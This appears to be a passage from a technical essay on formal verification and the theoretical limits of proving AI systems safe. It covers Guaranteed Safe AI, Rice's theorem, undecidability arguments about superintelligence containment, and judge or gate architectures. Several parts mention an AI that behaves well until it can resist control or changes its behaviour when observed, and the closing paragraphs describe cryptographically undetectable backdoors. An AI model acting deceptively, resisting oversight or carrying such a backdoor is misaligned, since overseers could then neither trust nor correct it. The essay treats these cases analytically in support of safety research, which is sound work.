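A verifier proves a claim only about the region it receives, so someone must also show that the region contains the inputs that matter. One safeNLP task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, including many that may not correspond to any sentence. It does not cover new rewordings that fall outside the box, or show that the language model placed the sentence correctly.

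The ACAS Xu properties have a similar limit. They restrict the advice the network gives in particular situations, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move afterwards. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a companion competition for verifying a network together with a mathematical model of the system it controls. Such a proof can cover what happens to the aircraft, if the model describes them correctly.

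### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this approach to AI systems in general. They combine three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

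The strongest certificate is a proof that the system satisfies the specification on every input. A weaker one proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The definition also allows an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier does more computation. "Safety" here has its everyday meaning and is not restricted to refutable properties.

The case for the proposal starts from the weaknesses of testing, such as hidden triggers and the difference between test inputs and real ones. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a capable AI system may increase this difference by changing its environment. They add that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later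 brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Let W be the set of histories that the world model allows when the system is running, and let S be the set of histories that satisfy the specification. The strongest certificate proves that W is contained in S. To conclude that the actual history will be safe, we also need the hypothesis that it belongs to W. This hypothesis is a sequent, and usually no observation can confirm it.

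For example, suppose a world model for collision avoidance assumes that no aircraft turns faster than three degrees per second, and a verifier proves that under this model the aircraft always stay 150 metres apart. One reliable radar record of an aircraft turning at four degrees per second would refute the model, but a million records of slower turns would not confirm it, because the next aircraft may turn faster. The system may still be safe after the model is refuted, but the proof no longer covers the situation. A monitor could detect the faster turn and hand control to a simpler backup system, if there is still time.

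No finite record can strictly refute a world model in which every broken sensor is eventually repaired, or one that assigns every possible record a nonzero probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the model allow for more than we expect to happen. If we raise the limit to ten degrees per second, the hypothesis is more likely to be true, but the theorem is harder to prove and may become false. A model that allows everything can never be wrong, but the only specification we can prove from it is one that allows everything.

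The gate that blocks emails after a revocation has a small certificate of this kind. Its world model includes the assumption that every email passes through the gate, its specification forbids sending email after a revocation, and a short proof by induction serves as the verifier. A forwarding rule on the mail server that lets email bypass the gate refutes the world model without revealing any error in the proof.

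### Objections and replies

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, while the harms people fear occur in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail. Driverless cars also rely partly on verified components, but no manufacturer offers a proof that its cars will never crash.

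Advocates can accept this distinction, since their definition makes every guarantee relative to a world model. They can also reply that testing depends on assumptions about the world too, and that writing them down in a formal model at least lets others examine them. This is a good defence of the method, but it does not support some advocates' stronger claim that provable systems could reliably prevent bioterrorism or the escape of a superintelligent AI. That claim requires the models to be true, and an intelligent adversary would look for errors in them.

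A more damaging objection is that some harms may be too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a machine that synthesises DNA only if the risk of harm is provably below some limit. Predicting the effect of a new virus from its genome may require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. It is even less clear how anyone would model the effect of a chatbot's answer on its reader's beliefs.

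The proposal allows approximate simulations. A model can be designed to overestimate the danger, and a verifier can use several models at once or a probability distribution over them. A synthesis machine could also be limited to an approved list of sequences, and its certificate would then need no model of the body. But biologists would have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine would reject many harmless sequences that nobody had assessed. There is no comparable list of approved effects that a chatbot may have on its readers.

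Critics also doubt that anyone can specify harm precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this is hard in general and suggest using definitions for particular settings, or several specifications at once. Keeping two aircraft 150 metres apart is easy to specify, but "Never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed" requires definitions of both harm and causation. The formal theories of each that Dalrymple and colleagues cite are still proposals.

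The approach is therefore most convincing for a system with a few measurable inputs, a well-understood environment and a specification in physical units. An assistant that writes emails has none of these, but developers can still certify parts of the software around it, including the gate that blocks its emails and the switch that stops it.

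## An AI whose full source code is available

A verifier with access to a network's weights can prove claims about infinitely many inputs, which no number of trials could confirm. Source code makes similar proofs possible for many individual AI programs, but a method that has to work for every program can establish little more from the code than from watching the programs run.

Suppose the assistant is a program that receives the log so far and returns its next action, which may be to do nothing. On some logs, a program may never return an action. Its behaviour consists of the logs on which it returns an action, together with the action it returns for each. A property is behavioural if any two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

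### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for every program. The ban on sending emails after a revocation is one such property. Let x be any program together with its input, and suppose an assistant responds to every log by running x and then, if x halts, sending an email. If x never halts, the assistant never acts, so it obeys the ban. If x halts, the assistant sends an email even after a revocation, so it breaks the ban. A checker that was right about every assistant could therefore be used to determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

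The same construction works for any other non-trivial behavioural property. We choose a program Q that has the property if a program that never answers lacks it, and lacks the property otherwise. We then write a program that runs x and, if x halts, behaves like Q. If x never halts, the program never answers, so we could again use a checker for the property to find out whether x halts.

*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that does not depend on whether a program that runs forever has the property. For each polynomial equation, Brossard writes two programs that search for a whole-number solution. If a solution exists, one of them then behaves like a program with the property and the other like a program without it. If there is no solution, both search forever and so behave identically. A checker for the property would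 give the two programs different answers exactly when the equation has a solution, so it could be used to determine whether any such equation has one, which no program can do.

### What code can confirm

A checker can confirm a behavioural property from source code if it eventually answers "yes" for every program that has the property and never answers "yes" for any other. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, such a checker exists if and only if some program can list a suitable set of finite tables of inputs and outputs. The set is suitable if a program has the property exactly when its behaviour includes at least one of the tables.

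If such a list exists, the checker runs the program on all logs in parallel until the answers complete one of the tables. The checker uses the source code only to run the program.

For the converse, suppose a checker confirms the property. We first show that any behaviour f with the property has a finite part that also has it. Suppose no finite part of f does. We number all finite logs and, for any program x, write a program y that responds to log n by running x for n steps. If x is still running, y answers as f would; otherwise y gets stuck. If x never halts, y behaves like f and has the property. If x halts, y answers on only finitely many logs and lacks the property. The checker would therefore confirm the property for y exactly when x never halts. By running x alongside the checker, we could then decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

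We must also show that adding answers to a behaviour cannot remove the property. Suppose f has the property, but some behaviour g that includes all of f's answers lacks it. We write a program that computes f's answer and, in parallel, runs x and then computes g's answer if x halts. The program returns whichever answer comes first, so it behaves like f if x never halts and like g if x halts, which gives the same contradiction. To list the tables, we write a program for each finite table and keep the tables whose programs the checker accepts.

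A finite table corresponds to a prefix, and the behaviours that include it form a basic open set of the Scott topology. A property that code can confirm for all programs must be a union of these sets, and a program must be able to list the tables that define them. This is the computable counterpart of the rule that confirmable properties are open. The listing requirement excludes some open properties, such as "the assistant sends after n ticks, and program n never halts", which no monitor can confirm in every case where it holds.

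We can prove Rice's theorem with the argument we used for logs without the Progress assumption, replacing the empty trace with a program that never answers.

### Programs that always answer

All these proofs use programs that may get stuck. Even if every program we examine is guaranteed to always answer, "the assistant never sends" still can't be confirmed from code. For any program x, we can write an assistant that runs x for n steps at the nth tick and sends if x has halted by then. This assistant always answers, and it never sends if and only if x never halts.

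The guarantee changes some of the theorems. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2018) summarises the classical results. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield, and independently Grigori Ceitin, proved that a checker with the code can decide exactly the properties it could decide by running the program. Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 that this does not hold for confirmation. He constructed a property that a checker can confirm from the code but not by running the program.

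*On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) gives a version of Friedberg's example, restated here for programs that print an endless sequence of ticks and sends. We call a number n simple if a program shorter than log₂ n − 1 bits can print n ticks followed by a send. The property is "the program never sends, or the number of ticks before its first send is simple".

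Given a program of k bits, a checker reads its first 2^(k+2) events, which is about 4.2 million for a 20-bit program. If they are all ticks, the checker answers "yes". This is correct even if the program sends later, because the number n of ticks before the send is at least 2^(k+2). So k is less than log₂ n − 1, and the program itself shows that n is simple. If the program sends within those events, the checker searches for a short enough program that prints the same beginning.

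If a program never sends, an observer without the code cannot confirm that it has the property. Fewer than half of the numbers up to any N are simple, because fewer than N/2 programs are short enough. So however many ticks pass without a send, the first one could still come after a number of ticks that is not simple.

The checker used only one fact from the code, its length. Hoyrup and Rojas prove the general result that, for confirming properties of a program that always answers, having its code is equivalent to having its behaviour and an upper bound on the length of the shortest program with that behaviour. The bound leaves only finitely many candidate programs. If all the candidates always answer, an observer can reject each one whose output differs from what they see, and run the checker on the rest. Once the checker has accepted every remaining candidate, the observer knows that the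 program has the property. The general proof is harder because some candidates may get stuck.

Hoyrup's paper considers languages in which every program always halts, such as one for the primitive recursive functions, where the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. In these languages, a checker with the source code can decide some properties that it could not confirm by running the program. One example uses a numbering of the programs and a computable function h that never decreases and grows without limit. A program has the property if, for every n, some program numbered at most h(n) produces the same first n outputs. For program i, the checker needs to examine only the finitely many values of n with h(n) < i, because program i itself meets the condition for all the others.

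| Programs that the checker must handle | Does code help to decide a property? | Does code help to confirm one? |
|---|---|---|
| all programs | no (Rice) | no (Rice–Shapiro) |
| all programs that always answer | no (Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Ceitin) | yes (Friedberg) |
| all programs in a language where every program always answers | yes (Hoyrup) | yes (Hoyrup) |

A bound on length is of little practical use for a large model. Seven billion parameters of 16 bits each take 112 billion bits, so the checker for Friedberg's property would have to read more than 2 to the power of 112 billion events.

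### Arguments that AI safety is undecidable

Several researchers have concluded from theorems like these that no one can verify that an advanced AI is safe. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no program can determine, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation before an explicitly harmful operation, just as our assistant ran x before sending an email.

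Alfonseca and colleagues infer that containing a superintelligence is impossible. They define containment as disabling a program if it would cause harm and allowing it to run otherwise, and their procedure has to decide which to do before the program runs. A gate can instead let the program run and block a harmful operation when the program requests it, without predicting whether the computation halts. The gate still has to recognise harmful operations, which may be very hard for reasons other than undecidability.

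They also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any computation and that its language contains a harmful operation. These assumptions do not imply that the superintelligence's harmfulness is undecidable. A calculator program could run any computation a user submits and print the result, yet contain no instruction that sends email. We can prove from its code that it never sends any, even though no program can predict which of its computations will halt.

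Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, makes a different claim, that nobody can reliably predict certain capabilities of advanced AI systems before they appear. "Monitorable" here means that an observer can accurately predict a system's advanced capabilities for any input, not that a final verdict remains possible after every prefix. The supporting arguments are informal. For example, a system may behave well until it is powerful enough to resist control, or may change its behaviour when it notices an observer. These are good reasons to distrust a record of good behaviour, but they do not show that every method of prediction must fail. One argument is circular, because Yampolskiy defines emergent properties as ones that nobody can detect in advance.

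*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI, along with several other results. One is Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita interprets the structures as hardware configurations and concludes that limiting an AI to finite hardware does not make its safety verifiable in general. He accepts that a program can check any one finite structure by exhaustive search. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not rule out proving a particular requirement for all finite structures.

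Another result concerns systems that modify themselves. Suppose a fixed update rule turns each program into a successor whose behaviour depends only on the behaviour of the original. Suppose also that a program that never answers and its successor both violate the requirement, while some compliant program has a successor that violates it. Then, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether it and its successor are either both compliant or both noncompliant.

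Gumbau Mezquita infers that no program can predict whether the successor will comply, even if we know that the current program does. The paper's example contradicts this. In it, a program must answer every input to comply, and the update rule removes every answer except the one to input 0. No successor answers every input, so a program that always predicts "no" is always correct.

A further theorem covers checkers that examine finitely many outputs of each version of a system and accept the version if those outputs are correct. For each such checker, some sequence of versions passes every check although every version violates the requirement. We would expect this from the limits of testing, but the theorem does not cover checkers that read the code. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs in finitely many steps, as the interval proofs for neural networks do, although Gumbau Mezquita argues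 that any checker that finishes in finite time can inspect only part of the behaviour. A small program can also check a proof about a much more complicated program, so a supervisor need not be as general as the system it supervises.

The results differ in what the checker has to handle:

| Result | What no checker can do | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues, harm | decide harm for every program and input | proofs about one given program |
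| Gumbau Mezquita, finite hardware | decide for every first-order requirement whether all finite structures satisfy it | one given requirement, or one given structure |
| Gumbau Mezquita, self-modification | decide for every program whether one given update rule preserves its status | one given program, or safer update rules |
| Gumbau Mezquita, finite tests | detect every violation from finitely many outputs of each version | checkers that use the code |

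### One program instead of all programs

A company that wants to deploy an assistant needs to evaluate only that assistant, not every possible program. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) replies to Alfonseca and colleagues that Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from determining whether a particular program has a property.

Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show the difficulty, but the example now illustrates this reply. A busy beaver is a program of a given size that writes as many symbols as possible before it halts. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2016, about 40 programs with five states remained that nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof.

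Having the full source code does not guarantee that we can find a proof of safety for every safe program. For any proof system that proves only truths and whose proofs a program can check, some program never halts although the system cannot prove it. Otherwise, we could confirm that a program never halts, whenever that was true, by searching through all proofs, and no procedure can do this for every program. An assistant that runs this program and sends an email only if it halts is safe because it never sends the email, but the system cannot prove that either.

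### Building systems that come with a proof

Developers can avoid such assistants by writing programs that are easy to prove safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should guarantee alignment through a system's architecture instead of trying to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model. If we start with components that have a property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, every resulting system has the property.

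*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) gives a simple construction in which a program called a judge examines each output of the model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always halt, the combined system produces only outputs that the judge accepts.

This approach loses no compliant behaviour when a gate can enforce the requirement. We can put any assistant behind the gate that blocks sends after a revocation, and the short proof about the gate then covers the combined system. The gate changes only non-compliant behaviour, so an assistant that already complied behaves as before. Every compliant assistant therefore has a version with the same behaviour and a proof of compliance, even though no program can identify all the compliant assistants.

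The judge has to examine everything the requirement depends on. Melo and colleagues warn that running a model repeatedly as an agent can invalidate a guarantee that covers only single outputs. For example, a judge that checks each payment separately and accepts any up to €500 does not enforce a daily cap of €500. The agent may also never stop, so Melo and colleagues recommend forcing it into a final state after a limited number of steps.

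Another approach, proof-carrying code, requires an AI to supply a proof that an action is safe before it acts. Checking the proof is fast, but Gumbau Mezquita points out that the AI cannot take a safe action whose proof is too long. The same method could cover self-modification if the AI had to prove that each new version still met the requirement. For instance, an assistant could keep changing how it writes emails without losing the guarantee, as long as no update altered the proof check.

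### Bounded memory and time

Turing's proof applies to programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states. If a program receives no further input and has not halted after 2^m steps, it must have repeated a state and will run forever. In principle, a second computer with little more than twice the memory can therefore determine whether the program halts by simulating it and counting the steps with a counter of m + 1 bits.

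Checking every case can take too long. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a check has to cover about 2^80 cases rather than 2^1,000,000. A billion computers that each checked a billion cases a second would finish 2^80 cases in two weeks. No physical computer would ever finish 2^1,000,000 cases, which is the number of possible states of just 125 kilobytes of memory.

Melo and colleagues also claim that alignment becomes decidable if a system always halts. This is true if inputs have a fixed length of L bits, since a program can then try all 2^L of them, but false if inputs can be finite texts of any length. Like the step-counting assistant, a system could run program x for as many steps as the text has characters and misbehave if x has halted by then. The system would halt on every text, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves would mean deciding whether x halts. The claim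 does hold if the system must also halt when the text never ends. By the compactness argument behind Berger's search, there is then a limit on how much of any text it reads, so a program can check every case.

Making a problem decidable in this way, as Nayebi's fixed horizon also does, often leaves it too large to solve. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking some requirements is PSPACE-hard even for finite systems, and concludes that no method faster than exponential exists if P ≠ PSPACE. However, that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.

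These results concern how the computing resources needed grow in the worst cases of a whole family of problems. A particular system may be much easier to check, especially if its designers intended it to be. A practical verifier can also answer "unknown" when a case is too hard, which keeps it sound but means it is no longer complete.

### Properties of a program's internal make-up

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of behaviour. Fox calls a property semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes, and syntactic otherwise. "The code has at most 100 lines" is easy to decide, and it is syntactic because we can add lines without changing the function.

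Fox's main example is a program that must not leak classified information. Suppose a program writes a secret into memory, erases it and then gives the same answers as a program that never wrote it. The two compute the same function, but someone who can read the memory learns the secret only from the first. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot show that this kind of containment is undecidable. This contradicts Alfonseca and colleagues, who consider only a program's effects on the world.

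If containment means that a secret never appears in memory, no program can decide containment for all programs. For any program x, we can write another program that runs x and writes the secret to memory only if x halts. Until then, it stores everything in an encoding in which the secret cannot appear. The secret therefore appears in memory exactly when x halts, so a program that could decide containment could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

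Fox similarly argues that intelligence and morality may be syntactic because they require speed, as when a driverless bus has less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and another car. A slow program and a fast one can compute the same function, so Rice's theorem does not apply. But requiring speed does not make a property decidable. The step-counting assistant does only about n steps of work at the nth tick, and we still cannot decide for every x whether it ever sends. Fox also proves that a property is undecidable if it holds for all programs with some particular behaviour, and for only finitely many programs because of their internal make-up.

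Whether these theorems apply to "the assistant's goal is to protect the user's money" depends on what having a goal means:

| Meaning of "has this goal" | What follows |
|---|---|
| On every log, the assistant acts as the goal requires. | The property is behavioural, so Rice and Rice–Shapiro apply. |
| The code or weights contain a particular item, such as a stated objective. | Rice's theorem does not apply, and a program can look for the item. |
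| Some internal part represents the goal and controls the assistant's choices on every log. | Rice's theorem does not apply, but the property may still be undecidable. |

Melo and colleagues say they study inner alignment, which concerns the objective a model has actually acquired. But their formal definition requires only that a judge accept the model's output for every input, which is the behavioural meaning in the first row.

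The third meaning is closest to what people usually want to know. An assistant that plans how to protect the user's money and one that looks up the same actions in a huge table behave identically, but only the planner represents the goal. This property can be undecidable. Suppose the planner runs a program x for n steps at the nth tick and switches to a different goal if x has halted. The original goal then controls the assistant forever exactly when x never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every x.

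Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, would first have to define which patterns in a network's weights or activations count as representing a goal, then find evidence that these patterns control the model's choices. For example, if they altered the pattern representing the goal of protecting the user's money, the assistant should become more willing to make risky payments. Success on a hundred invoices would not establish how the assistant handles others. To predict its behaviour on all invoices, we would need the sequent "the network contains this pattern ⊢ it never pays a forged invoice", which someone would have to prove from the weights or accept as a hypothesis.

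To show that a model has no harmful goal, researchers would also have to rule out every other pattern that could take control. Full access to the network may not be enough. Yampolskiy describes work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors, which let an attacker change a classifier's output by slightly altering its input. For some kinds of network, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish a network with such a backdoor from a normally trained one, even with access to all its code. The attacker can keep to the prescribed training method and data, and manipulate only the random numbers. To exclude this kind of backdoor, a developer would therefore have to control how the training program generates its random numbers, as well as inspect the finished network.
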